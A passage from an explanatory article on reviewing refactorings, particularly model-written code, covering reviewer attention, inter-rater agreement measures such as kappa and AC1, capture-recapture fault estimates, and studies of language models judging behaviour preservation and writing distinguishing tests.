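The drop in detection between the first and last file fits the idea that attention fades during a review. Reviewers in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. The researchers also examined 219,476 pull requests in 138 Java projects and found that files shown later received fewer comments, even after accounting for factors such as the number of changed lines. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a reviewer may do better to start with the code where a mistake would do the most damage.

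*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that identified a security defect with 374 that let one through. Reviewers were less likely to identify the defect if the change spanned more directories or if they had carried out more reviews in total, and more likely if the review took longer.

The researchers sensibly recommend sharing out reviews to prevent fatigue, but the total number of reviews someone has done doesn't measure how tired they are. Experienced reviewers may get the most difficult changes. Reviewers caught 516 of the 890 security defects in the study, but this doesn't mean they catch 58% of security defects in general, because the researchers selected the caught and missed defects for comparison.

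Splitting a large refactoring into small commits lets the reviewer check one commit, take a break and continue with the next. It also limits the number of preconditions the reviewer has to keep in mind at once.

### Reviewing code that a model wrote

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people read code more carefully when they are told that a model wrote it. The study tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Some parts carried a label attributing them to a language model, along with the supposed prompt. In fact, people had written all of the code before October 2021, and different participants saw the same parts with and without the label.

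Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, by up to 60%, or about 15 seconds, for one 25-line section. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that participants read no more thoroughly. That conclusion seems a bit too strong, because someone can think harder about a line without reading it in smaller steps.

The researchers planted faults in all four files but didn't count how many the participants found, so we can't tell from this study whether the extra time helped them find bugs. The researchers do, however, cite an earlier study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs.

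The interviews suggest that the label can also lead people to look in the wrong place. Twelve participants said they used different criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted language models more tended to expect sound logic and look for problems with style and consistency, while those who trusted them less concentrated on the logic. For a refactoring, it makes sense to check the logic first whoever wrote the code, since the purpose of the change was to make the code readable.

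Seven participants also compared the code with the prompt to see whether the model had done what was asked. This helps reviewers spot extra edits. But a prompt to "tidy up" `total` doesn't mention tax-exempt goods, so the reviewer also has to compare the new code with the old.

### What a careful reading costs

Mkaouer (2022) describes a comparison at Xerox of 171 pull requests that contained refactoring with 171 that did not. Those with refactoring took longer to review and led to longer discussions. *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports a survey in which reviewers at the same company described many difficulties with refactored code.

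Liu and colleagues spent 42 person-days on manual checking. If all of that time had gone into the 313 solutions, each would have taken about an hour of work in total, or a little over 20 minutes for each of the three readers, assuming eight-hour days. The true figure must be lower, because the developers also spent part of the 42 days judging whether 825 refactorings that the models had made earlier in the study were worthwhile.

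A reviewer can spend twenty minutes on a function that sets prices, but not on every edit by an agent that produces hundreds a day. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) argues that traditional review can no longer keep up with the size and complexity of AI-generated changes. It proposes Spotlight, a tool in which a language model picks out the parts of a diff that most need attention and rates their severity. This saves time if the model picks the right parts, but a reviewer may hardly look at the others.

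*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should take over most reviews, leaving people to approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which somebody is legally accountable. Deciding which changes are high-risk is difficult. The edit to `total` replaces two lines with one, passes the existing tests and looks routine, so a rule based on the size of the change would probably let it through without human review. A rule based on what the code does, such as requiring a person to read any change to pricing code, would ensure that someone reviewed it.

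To make a refactoring easier to review, Mkaouer recommends that whoever submits it explain why the change is needed, which refactorings it contains and what effect they have. A programmer can ask the model for the same explanation and compare it with the diff. The explanation may be incomplete or wrong, but if it mentions only an inlined variable and the diff also contains a rewritten `if`, the reviewer can start with the `if`.

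## What agreement between reviewers shows

Studies of refactoring often support their reviewers' verdicts with a figure for how closely the reviewers agreed, such as the kappa of 0.82 for the three readers in Liu and colleagues' study. This figure helps readers judge whether another reviewer would have given the same verdicts, but they can easily mistake it for evidence that the verdicts are right.

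### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, independently judge the same 100 candidate refactorings and flag those that they think change behaviour:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A passes | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of candidates that get the same verdict from both reviewers. Here it is (2 + 88)/100, or 90%.

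Two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose their flags at random. If A and B each flagged a random 7% of candidates, they would both flag 0.49% (0.07 × 0.07) and both pass 86.49% (0.93 × 0.93), so they would agree on about 87%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For A and B, this gives (0.90 − 0.8698)/(1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative kappa means less.

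Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. A and B disagree on 10% of candidates, and chance alone would make them disagree on 13%. Their disagreement is 77% of the chance level, so kappa is 1 − 0.77, or 0.23.

Many papers describe kappa values in words using Landis and Koch's scale, which calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch admitted these limits are arbitrary.

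A kappa based on so few flags is also very uncertain. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.56 for A and B, so we can't be sure they agree more than chance would predict.

### Why rare faults lower kappa

If A and B had flagged the same 45 candidates and passed the same 45, again with five flags each that the other didn't share, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80 instead of 0.23. In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called it a paradox that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. This happens when one verdict is much more common than the other, because chance agreement is then high too. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), the effect becomes noticeable once one verdict accounts for more than about 60% of cases. Most reviewers of refactorings pass far more than 60% of candidates.

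*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives an extreme example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases, but kappa is −0.05. If these were refactorings, both reviewers would have passed the same 90, and each would have flagged five that the other passed. They would not have agreed on any fault, so a kappa near zero seems about right.

The raw agreement figure, 90%, is the misleading one. Vach and Gerke (2023) note in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that raters who rarely give one of the verdicts can't disagree very often. A and B flag seven candidates each, so they can disagree on at most 14, and their raw agreement can't fall below 86%. The observed 90% is only four points above that minimum.

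Kappa has a second oddity, which is harder to defend. When two pairs of raters agree equally often, the pair that differs more in strictness can get the higher kappa, because its raters would agree less often by chance. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare pairs of raters who agree on 60 of 100 cases. In one pair, one rater says yes to 60 cases and the other to 70, and kappa is 0.13. In another, one says yes to 60 and the other to 30, and kappa is 0.26. A study should therefore also report how many candidates each reviewer flagged.

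Looking at each pair separately helps when there are more than two reviewers. Vanbelle and colleagues use an example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heartbeats as normal or abnormal. The obstetricians' kappa is 0.45, but it rises to 0.75 without one obstetrician who called far more recordings abnormal than the others. A low kappa among reviewers of refactorings could likewise come from one strict reviewer, who might be wrong or might be the only one finding the faults.

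### Agreement on each verdict

Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each verdict. If both reviewers flag a candidates, both pass d, and they disagree on b, then

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b)

For A and B, positive agreement is 4/14, or 29%, and negative agreement is 176/186, or 95%. When one of them flags a candidate, there is only a 29% chance that the other flags it too. Raw agreement hides this because it averages the two figures, weighted by how common each verdict is. Here positive agreement has a weight of 7% and negative agreement has a weight of 93%.

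Positive agreement also helps to explain kappa. When both reviewers flag the same share f of candidates,

κ = (positive agreement − f) / (1 − f)

If f is small, kappa is only slightly lower than positive agreement. A low kappa for a rare fault therefore mostly means that the reviewers flag different candidates, which a team would want to know.

Some researchers prefer AC1, a measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some cases and toss a coin for the rest. He estimates the share of cases decided by coin toss as 4f(1 − f), where f is the average share of positive verdicts. Half of the tosses produce agreement, so chance agreement is 2f(1 − f). For A and B, this gives an estimate of 13%, compared with 87% under kappa.

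The table shows what happens if each reviewer still flags seven candidates but the overlap changes.

| | Both flag 2 | Overlap expected by chance | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| Positive agreement | 29% | 7% | 0% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0 | −0.08 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

AC1 is 0.84 even when the reviewers have no flags in common. That is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, though Vach and Gerke rightly object to using the scale for AC1. They also point out that 2f(1 − f), AC1's estimate of chance agreement, is how often two independent raters would be expected to disagree, which makes it an odd estimate.

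Shankar and Bangdiwala see AC1's stability as an advantage. They recommend another measure, the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when one verdict is rare. If A and B had no flags in common, their B-statistic would drop only from 0.89 to 0.85. This stability may suit a study of overall consistency, but a reviewer of refactorings mainly cares about the rare faults, and neither measure shows much about those. Publishing the four counts is simplest, because anyone can then calculate the measure they prefer.

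### When both reviewers miss the same fault

All of these measures compare reviewers with each other, so reviewers can score highly on them and still be wrong. Shankar and Bangdiwala call agreement between reviewers "reliability" and agreement with a known right answer "validity".

Suppose 12 of the 100 candidates really do change behaviour, and neither reviewer raises any false alarms:

| What the reviewers flag | Kappa | Faults found by at least one | Faults missed by both |
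|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the same 5 faults | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Each flags 6 faults that the other misses | −0.06 | 12 | 0 |

The reviewers with perfect agreement miss seven faults, while the pair with worse-than-chance agreement together catch every fault. A team that wants to find as many faults as possible may therefore benefit from choosing reviewers who notice different things, although this will lower its kappa.

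Reviewers often share habits and information that can lead them to the same mistake. Two Python programmers may both have used `rate or 0.2` so often that neither considers a rate of zero. If both read only the diff, neither will see that a function defined elsewhere uses up an ID each time the new code calls it. They may also have read the same reassuring explanation from the model that wrote the code. A third reviewer with the same habits and information would probably miss these faults too.

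### What the published kappas measure

The readers in Liu and colleagues' study gave each solution one of five grades: excellent, good, poor, failed (no refactoring) or buggy. The kappa of 0.82 covers all five grades together. It is a Fleiss's kappa, the version for several raters, which treats all disagreements alike, so one between excellent and good counts as much as one between excellent and buggy. Since only 22 of the 313 solutions ended up as buggy, the figure depends mostly on how consistently the readers distinguished the other grades.

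The readers could even have reached a kappa of 0.82 if no two of them had initially flagged the same buggy solution. Given how common each grade was, a kappa of 0.82 means that an average pair of readers disagreed on about 10% of solutions. Suppose that only one reader had flagged each of the 22 buggy solutions at first, and that the other two had agreed on a different grade. Two of the three pairs would then disagree on each of these solutions, so an average pair would disagree on 4.7% of all solutions (22 × 2/3 ÷ 313), well within the 10%. The readers probably did better than this, but the published kappa doesn't rule it out. A separate kappa for "buggy" would help, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) advises researchers always to check the figure for each category.

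Liu and colleagues suggest that the high kappa makes the ratings reliable. This is reasonable for the quality grades, because experienced developers' opinions are about the best evidence of whether code is well written. But whether a program's behaviour has changed is a question of fact, and three developers can agree on the wrong answer.

In a study by Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues, two researchers judged 229 attempts each by GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at refactoring short examples from Fowler's catalogue. Kappa was 0.864 for GPT-4o-mini ("almost perfect" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale) and 0.774 for DeepSeek ("substantial"), but the researchers probably disagreed about equally often on both models. They judged 58% of GPT-4o-mini's attempts successful and 80% of DeepSeek's. If each researcher's own success rates were close to these, both kappas correspond to raw agreement of about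 93%, with roughly 15 disagreements for GPT-4o-mini and 16 for DeepSeek. Kappa is lower for DeepSeek mainly because success was more common.

The researchers also judged attempts by whether they achieved the purpose of the refactoring in Fowler's catalogue, rather than by whether they preserved behaviour. Of the 45 DeepSeek attempts they judged unsuccessful, 39 came from a prompt that didn't name the refactoring. Many of those may have preserved behaviour while improving the code in some other way. Two reviewers can easily agree that a model didn't extract a variable without checking whether the code still handles an empty list the same way.

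Both studies used discussion to settle disputed verdicts. In Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues' study, the two researchers discussed every conflict. In Liu and colleagues' study, the three readers discussed a solution only if at least one of them had called it buggy, and otherwise the study used the median of their grades. Discussion can help, especially if someone produces an input like `total(100, 0)` that settles the matter, but the reviewer who was right may also give in to a more confident colleague. Agreement after a discussion is 100% either way, so it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. The discussions in Liu and colleagues' study also could not uncover a bug that all three readers had missed, because nobody would have called that solution buggy.

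Some researchers drop the disputed cases instead. When building their dataset, Liu and colleagues discarded any candidate whose three expert checks didn't match. This makes the dataset cleaner, but measuring reviewers' accuracy only on undisputed cases would leave out the hardest ones.

### Planted faults and checks by execution

To find out how many faults reviewers miss, a team can give them some faults it already knows about, as Fregnan and colleagues did in their experiment with five Java files. For refactorings, it could work like this:

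1. Take some refactorings that have passed thorough checks.
2. Make a small change to the behaviour of each, such as replacing a test for `None` with `or`.
3. Run the old and new code on an input that shows the difference, to make sure that the fault is real.
4. Mix these among ordinary candidates, without telling the reviewers which are which.
5. Save each reviewer's verdicts before any discussion.
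6. Count how many planted faults each reviewer found, and how many they found between them.
7. Remove the planted faults before anyone merges the code.

If A and B together find 12 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. If they also find 12 real faults, and real faults are about as hard to spot as planted ones, there would be around 20 real faults in total (12 ÷ 0.6), though the interval allows for anything from 15 to 31. Easy planted faults make the reviewers look better than they are, so it is a good idea to base them on mistakes that models have made, such as the missing second null check in JGit. Adding harmless but unusual refactorings shows how often the reviewers raise false alarms.

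The first verdicts are worth keeping even if the team cares only about the final decisions. They show which reviewer found each fault and whether discussion corrected mistakes or introduced them.

When a reviewer flags a candidate, running both versions of the code on the input that prompted the flag shows whether the reviewer was right. The faults that both reviewers missed are among the 88 candidates they both passed, so the team should also test a random sample of those with generated inputs and a few awkward values.

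A small sample is only a rough check. If six of the 88 were faulty, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them about 7% of the time. The tests must also be independent of the reviewers. If a reviewer who overlooked a rate of zero also sets the fuzzer's limits, the fuzzer may never try zero.

### Estimating how many faults nobody found

The overlap between two reviewers' flags can also give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some deer, release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small. In software inspections, each reviewer counts as one catch and each fault as an animal. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates this use to 1992.

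If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ faults, of which m are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

A and B found seven faults each and had two in common. Since B found two of A's seven, B probably finds about two sevenths of all faults. If B's seven faults are two sevenths of the total, the total is 7 × 7 / 2 = 24.5, or about 24. A and B flagged 12 different candidates between them, so about 12 more faults would remain among the candidates they both passed.

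This estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 16 with three shared faults instead of two, 49 with one, and undefined with none.

The estimate also assumes that every flag is a real fault. If three of the five flags that each reviewer raised alone were false alarms, each would have found only four faults, and the estimate would fall to 8 (4 × 4 / 2). The flagged candidates therefore need to be checked by running the code before the estimate is made.

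The formula's most doubtful assumption is that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 25 faults. Five are so obvious that both reviewers always find them, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 20. On average, each finds seven faults, and they have 5.2 in common. The estimate is then about 9 (7 × 7 / 5.2), little more than a third of the true number. The obvious faults increase the overlap, which makes it look as if the reviewers have found nearly everything. In the earlier case where both flagged the same 5 of 12 faults, the formula would give an estimate of 5, with none left to find.

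Reviewers who specialise can cause the opposite error. If one concentrates on exceptions and the other on concurrency, they will find few of the same faults, and the estimate may be much too high.

Studies of real inspections have mostly found that capture-recapture estimates are too low. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) compared estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates how many faults remain,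 and they propose correcting it with a factor based on past experience.

With only two reviewers, an estimate of 12 remaining faults is a good reason to recheck the candidates they both passed, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop looking. Asking the reviewers what share of the faults they think they found may also work. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors made this kind of estimate and the median error was zero, so the guesses weren't generally too high or too low, though any single guess could have been far off.

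## Asking a language model whether behaviour changed

A language model can also read a refactoring to check whether behaviour changed. In one test by Gheyi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 took about 25 seconds and cost about 1.4 cents per refactoring, so a team could check every change this way, including those nobody has time to read. How much to trust the answer depends on what the reviewer asks the model for.

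| Request | What the model sees | What it returns | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether behaviour changed | Both versions in full | Yes or no, usually with reasons | Read the code again |
| Judge the diff | Only the changed lines and a few around them | Yes or no, usually with reasons | Read the code again, including the parts the model didn't see |
| Find an input that tells the versions apart | Both versions and the permitted inputs | A call and the result expected from each version | Run the call on both versions |
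| Write tests | Both versions, or the diff and the code that calls it | A test file | Run the tests on both versions |

A yes or no from the model doesn't establish whether behaviour changed, even with a page of reasons attached. An input or a test is more useful because the reviewer can run it on both versions, however the model produced it. If the input is permitted and the two versions behave differently, behaviour has changed. If they behave the same, the model was wrong about that input, and finding this out took only a few seconds.

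If the model finds no such input, the question stays open.

### A distinguishing input for `total`

The request should include both versions of the function, the permitted inputs and the behaviours that count. For `total`, it could read:

> Here are two versions of a Python function. The price is a whole number from 1 to 10,000. The rate is either missing or a number from 0 to 1. Find a call for which the versions return different prices or only one raises an exception. Give the call and the result you expect from each version. If you can't find one, list the kinds of input you considered.

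A good answer would be `total(100, 0)`, with expected results of 100 and 120. The reviewer then runs one line:

```python
print(old_total(100, 0), new_total(100, 0))
```

Python prints `100 120.0`, so the refactoring changed the behaviour. If the model had suggested `total(100, 0.5)`, both versions would have returned 150 and the reviewer could have dismissed the suggestion.

The last sentence of the request is useful when the model finds nothing. If the model's list covers missing rates, small rates and large rates but not zero, the reviewer can see the gap and try zero.

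### ChatGPT's verdict on its own refactorings

An early study shows that a language model's yes or no can be weak evidence about whether behaviour changed. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Code Refactoring Capabilities*, DePalma, Miminoshvili and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5, now long obsolete, 40 Java programs of 20 to 50 lines and asked it to improve each one in eight ways, such as readability or performance. They report that 311 of the 320 refactorings (97.2%) preserved behaviour.

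The 97.2% is the share of ChatGPT's own refactorings that preserved behaviour according to ChatGPT's answers. The researchers first told it to remember the original program, then pasted the refactored one into a second message and asked, "Does this Java code preserve the behavior of the above code segment?" They also used PMD, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in source code without running it, but they don't describe running any of the programs.

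Some of the edits in the paper look risky. ChatGPT replaced `addFirst()` with `add()`, which puts a new item at the end of a Java list instead of the beginning. It also replaced `equals()` with `==`, which checks whether two variables refer to the same object, so two separate copies of the same text may no longer count as equal. Either edit could be harmless, for example if the order of the list doesn't matter, but somebody would have to run the program or read it closely to find out. The researchers also found 15 compiler errors in the 40 programs that ChatGPT had refactored to reduce coupling (how much parts of a program depend on each other), and code that doesn't compile can't preserve behaviour. One program can produce several errors, so the 15 errors are consistent with the nine rejections.

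Six of the nine rejections were for versions of the same program, in which a call used the wrong variable and the program never finished. ChatGPT could evidently spot some serious mistakes, but nobody knows how many it missed.

### How often a yes or no is right

To measure how well a language model detects changes in behaviour, researchers need refactorings for which they already know the answer. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira, 2025) used 70 faulty refactorings of short Java and Python programs, taken from known bugs in refactoring tools. The researchers asked mostly small models, which can run on a laptop, whether the new program compiled and kept its behaviour. An answer counted as correct only if the explanation was also right.

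Microsoft's Phi-4 did best among the models that ran on a laptop, with 50 correct answers (71.4%). It rejected another 15 refactorings for the wrong reason, for instance claiming that code wouldn't compile when the real problem was a change in behaviour. Counting only the yes-or-no answers would have raised its score to 93%. But since all 70 refactorings were faulty, a model could get 100% on that measure by rejecting everything.

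The paper's best result, 84.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, combines the findings of two models. The researchers ran o3-mini-high only on the 21 bugs that o1-mini had missed, then added the 10 it found to the 49 that o1-mini had already found.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, used a more balanced set of 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. The best of 17 models, o3-mini, scored 78.0%, but its results varied a lot with the type of program:

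| Type of pair | Accuracy of o3-mini |
|---|---|
| Python programs with renamed variables | 88.2% |
| Short programs in assembly language, one of them heavily optimised | 84.5% |
| Python solutions that use different algorithms | 84.2% |
| Python solutions with different algorithms and renamed variables | 83.2% |
| C programs with some code removed | 68.8% |
| Programs for graphics processors, rearranged for speed | 59.0% |

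On the graphics programs, o3-mini correctly identified only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the non-equivalent ones. Models tended to assume that code that looked very different also behaved differently. The non-equivalent pairs in this group came from unrelated programs, so the 90.5% isn't very impressive. When the researchers took an equivalent pair and deleted a command that makes parallel threads wait for each other, o3-mini still called the programs equivalent. It answered correctly after a hint that such commands were missing. A reviewer who notices a suspicious edit may therefore do better to ask about that edit than about the whole change.

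These models are old, and most of the pairs aren't refactorings. But the bias towards "not equivalent" could be a problem for large refactorings, which make code look different on purpose.

### Judging the diff alone

Sending a model only the diff is cheaper than sending a whole project, but it leaves out the rest of the code. Oliveira and colleagues tried this with 217 refactorings that the Python tool Rope had made in TextBlob, a text-processing library. A programmer with ten years' experience, also working from the diffs alone, judged that 64 of them changed behaviour.

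The researchers asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, about each diff three times and took the majority answer. It agreed with the programmer in 84% of cases. Always answering "preserved" would have matched the programmer in 71% of cases but found no behaviour changes. The model found about 58 of the 64 changes and raised about 29 false alarms. Its three answers were identical for only 78% of the diffs, so a single answer is less reliable than it looks.

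GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, flagged 197 of the 217 refactorings, including all 64 that the programmer had marked. If the programmer's labels are right, the other 133 flags were false alarms, and GPT-5.2 was correct on only 39% of the refactorings, far less often than the small model.

In at least some of these cases, though, GPT-5.2 has the better argument. In one refactoring, Rope removed a public method, `upper()`. The programmer approved the change because the diff showed no calls to the method. GPT-5.2 objected that any code elsewhere that called it would now fail. TextBlob is a library that other people install, so nobody can rule out such calls. Other objections were far-fetched. When Rope moved an expression into a new method, GPT-5.2 warned that a subclass might one day define a method with the same name, which is true of almost any extracted method.

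Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as observable behaviour. The prompt defined this, but it didn't say whether to consider callers outside the project. A reviewer could avoid many false alarms by adding a sentence on that point.

The small model also missed a more straightforward bug. Rope had moved a value into a new function but placed the function below the class that uses it. Python runs a file from top to bottom, so importing the file fails. GPT-5.2 noticed the bug, but trying to import the file would also have revealed it.

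Despite its false alarms, the small model was useful for finding bugs. Rope's developers accepted 12 of the 13 bugs the researchers reported.

### Opinions compared with executed tests

Ayub and colleagues checked 183 Java commits in two ways, so the models' opinions can be compared with the results of executed tests. Their tool, SemaDiff, tests both versions through code that calls the changed part. They also asked models to judge directly from the diff whether behaviour had changed.

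| Method | Behaviour changes found (of 95) | False alarms (of 88) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict from GPT-5 | 87 | 16 |
| Direct verdict from DeepSeek | 82 | 17 |
| SemaDiff with GPT-5 | 53 | 0 |

GPT-5 found many more changes when asked directly than when it wrote tests, but it also wrongly flagged 16 harmless commits. SemaDiff raises fewer false alarms even with a weaker model. It found only half of the changes with DeepSeek and a fifth with a Llama model, but raised no false alarms with either. A weak model writes tests that don't compile or that miss the difference, but its tests can't make two equivalent programs give different results.

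The figure of 53 may understate what tests can do. The researchers counted any added functionality as a change in behaviour, even making a private method public. SemaDiff's tests have to compile on both versions, so they can't call a method that is private in either version.

More than half of these commits changed behaviour, which is a much larger share than most reviewers will see. In Liu and colleagues' study, reviewers judged 7% of the models' refactorings to be buggy. Suppose that 7 out of 100 candidates change behaviour, and that GPT-5 detects changes and raises false alarms at the same rates as in the table:

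- It flags 92% of the 7 faulty candidates, or about 6.
- It flags 18% of the 93 harmless ones, or about 17.

Only about one flag in four would then be right, so a reviewer who treated every flag as a fault would reject many good refactorings. But if the reviewer asks for a distinguishing input for each of the 23 flagged candidates and runs it, most of the real faults should be easy to confirm. If a flag comes without such an input, the reviewer has a reason to read the code.

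### Newer models that have to supply a test

In a 2026 study, Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 faulty refactorings from bug reports about Java editors, of which 185 didn't compile and 41 changed behaviour. The model had to say whether each refactoring was safe, failed to compile or changed behaviour. If it answered "changed behaviour", it also had to write a test as evidence. The answer counted only if the test compiled with both versions of the code, passed on one and failed on the other.

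| Model | Compilation errors identified (of 185) | Behaviour changes shown by a test (of 41) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 144 | 38 | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 174 | 38 | 93.8% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 176 | 38 | 94.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 178 | 40 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185 | 40 | 99.6% |
| Always answering "doesn't compile" | 185 | 0 | 81.9% |

The last row is my calculation's baseline rather than a model, and it beats GPT-OSS-20B overall.

 

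The middle column matters most, because a compiler finds every error in the first column anyway. Its results are encouraging for this way of asking, since even the weakest model in the table produced a working test for 38 of the 41 changes in behaviour.

Refactored code should be compiled before a language model checks it, because the compiler catches compilation errors that a model can miss. For example, a NetBeans refactoring produced the expression `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`, which doesn't compile because Java doesn't allow method calls on primitive values. GPT-5.4 wrongly classified the refactoring as safe in all five attempts, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B was correct every time.

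To measure false alarms, the researchers used 50 refactorings that had passed SafeRefactor's generated tests. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected two and GPT-OSS-20B seven. For both of its rejections, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that used reflection, a Java feature that lets a program inspect its own fields and methods by name. The researchers had decided not to count differences detected through reflection. So when a test gives different results on the two versions, the reviewer still has to check that it uses the code in a permitted way.

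The results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With the temperature at zero, which makes the answers as predictable as possible, GPT-5.4 demonstrated only 24 of the 41 changes in behaviour instead of 38, and it called 15 of the other 17 safe. A team that sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers should first check how this affects the detection rate.

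The high scores may not carry over to ordinary work. The programs were tiny, and some of the bug reports have been public since 2005, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers added comments, unused variables and similar clutter to the original programs, which hardly changed the scores, but they note that a model could still recognise the altered programs. A model that remembers a bug can still write a valid test for it, though it might do worse on a bug that nobody has reported before.

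### Asking which version is better

Some studies of models as reviewers don't ask them whether behaviour changed. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) showed models 146 pairs of Java methods, before and after a refactoring, and asked which version was clearer and easier to maintain. They report that ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with human reviewers in 91.8% of cases and LLaMA 4 Scout in 82.9%.

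The researchers kept only refactorings that two human reviewers both considered correct, and they counted a model as agreeing whenever it preferred the refactored version. A model that always chose the refactored version would therefore have scored 100%, more than either model tested. The prompt also seems to have shown the original first every time, so a model that tended to pick the second option would have scored well too. The agreement between the two models is also unconvincing, because the paper reports a kappa of 0.73 but its own counts give about 0.09.

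In one case, ChatGPT chose the original code and gave as its reason that moving code into a new method might lose functionality, although the new method only gathered repeated checks in one place. In other cases, the models' explanations cited tidy formatting or better names and missed duplicated logic. A reviewer checking behaviour should leave words like "better" and "cleaner" out of the request, since the model's version of `total` is arguably both.

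### Mistakes that author and judge share

A model that writes `rate or 0.2` may also accept the line when it reviews the change. A current model would probably catch this mistake because it is well known, but a model may overlook any mistake that it tends to make.

None of these studies measures how much it matters whether a model is judging its own work. DePalma and colleagues had the same model write and judge the refactorings, but they did not independently check its verdicts. In the other studies, the changes came from refactoring tools, human programmers, compilers or programming contests, not from the model judging them.

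One remedy is to use a different model as the judge, and some evidence suggests that this helps. In the 2025 study by Gheyi and colleagues, o3-mini-high found 10 of the 21 bugs that o1-mini had missed, although both models come from OpenAI. In the 2026 study, GPT-5.4 called one faulty renaming safe in all five attempts, and a sixth would probably have failed too. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B all caught the fault on their first attempt.

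GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each missed three of the 41 changes in behaviour on their first attempt, with no misses in common. If their mistakes were completely unrelated, this would happen about 79% of the time. Three misses each are too few to show whether the two models share a weakness. Different companies train their models on much of the same public code, so some shared weaknesses seem likely.

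The other remedy is to run the code. Even if two models wrongly agree that `total` is unchanged, running `total(100, 0)` in both versions shows that the prices differ. Execution catches a shared mistake only on inputs that somebody has tried. If neither model suggests testing zero, the reviewer sees only passing tests.

The inputs should therefore come from more than one source, such as a second model, a fuzzer, sales records or the reviewer's own list of awkward values. An extra source doesn't always add much. When Ayub and colleagues replaced the language model in SemaDiff with the test generator Randoop, the new version correctly classified none of the commits that the original had got wrong. But a list of awkward values takes almost no time to run, and one that includes zero would be enough for `total`.

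## Replaying the refactoring with a trusted tool or proving equivalence

In the JGit example, GPT-4 inlined a variable correctly but dropped a `null` check while rewriting nearby code. A programmer who wants the refactoring but doesn't trust the code can discard GPT-4's version and inline the variable with an editor's refactoring command. In this approach, called replay, the model only chooses the refactoring and a conventional tool makes the edit. If no tool offers the right command, the reviewer can try to prove that the old and new code are equivalent.

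### Letting an editor redo the work

Liu and colleagues automated replay for Java with a tool they named RefactoringMirror. It works in four steps:

1. Compare the original code with the model's version and list the refactorings that the model performed.
2. Work out the details of each one, such as where a new variable belongs and which expressions it replaces.
3. Discard the model's code.
4. Apply the same refactorings to the original with IntelliJ IDEA's refactoring engine, the part of the editor that carries out such commands.

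ReExtractor, an existing detection tool, does the first step, but it reports little beyond the fact that someone extracted a variable. The researchers therefore had to write separate code for each type of refactoring, both to recover the missing details and to operate IntelliJ.

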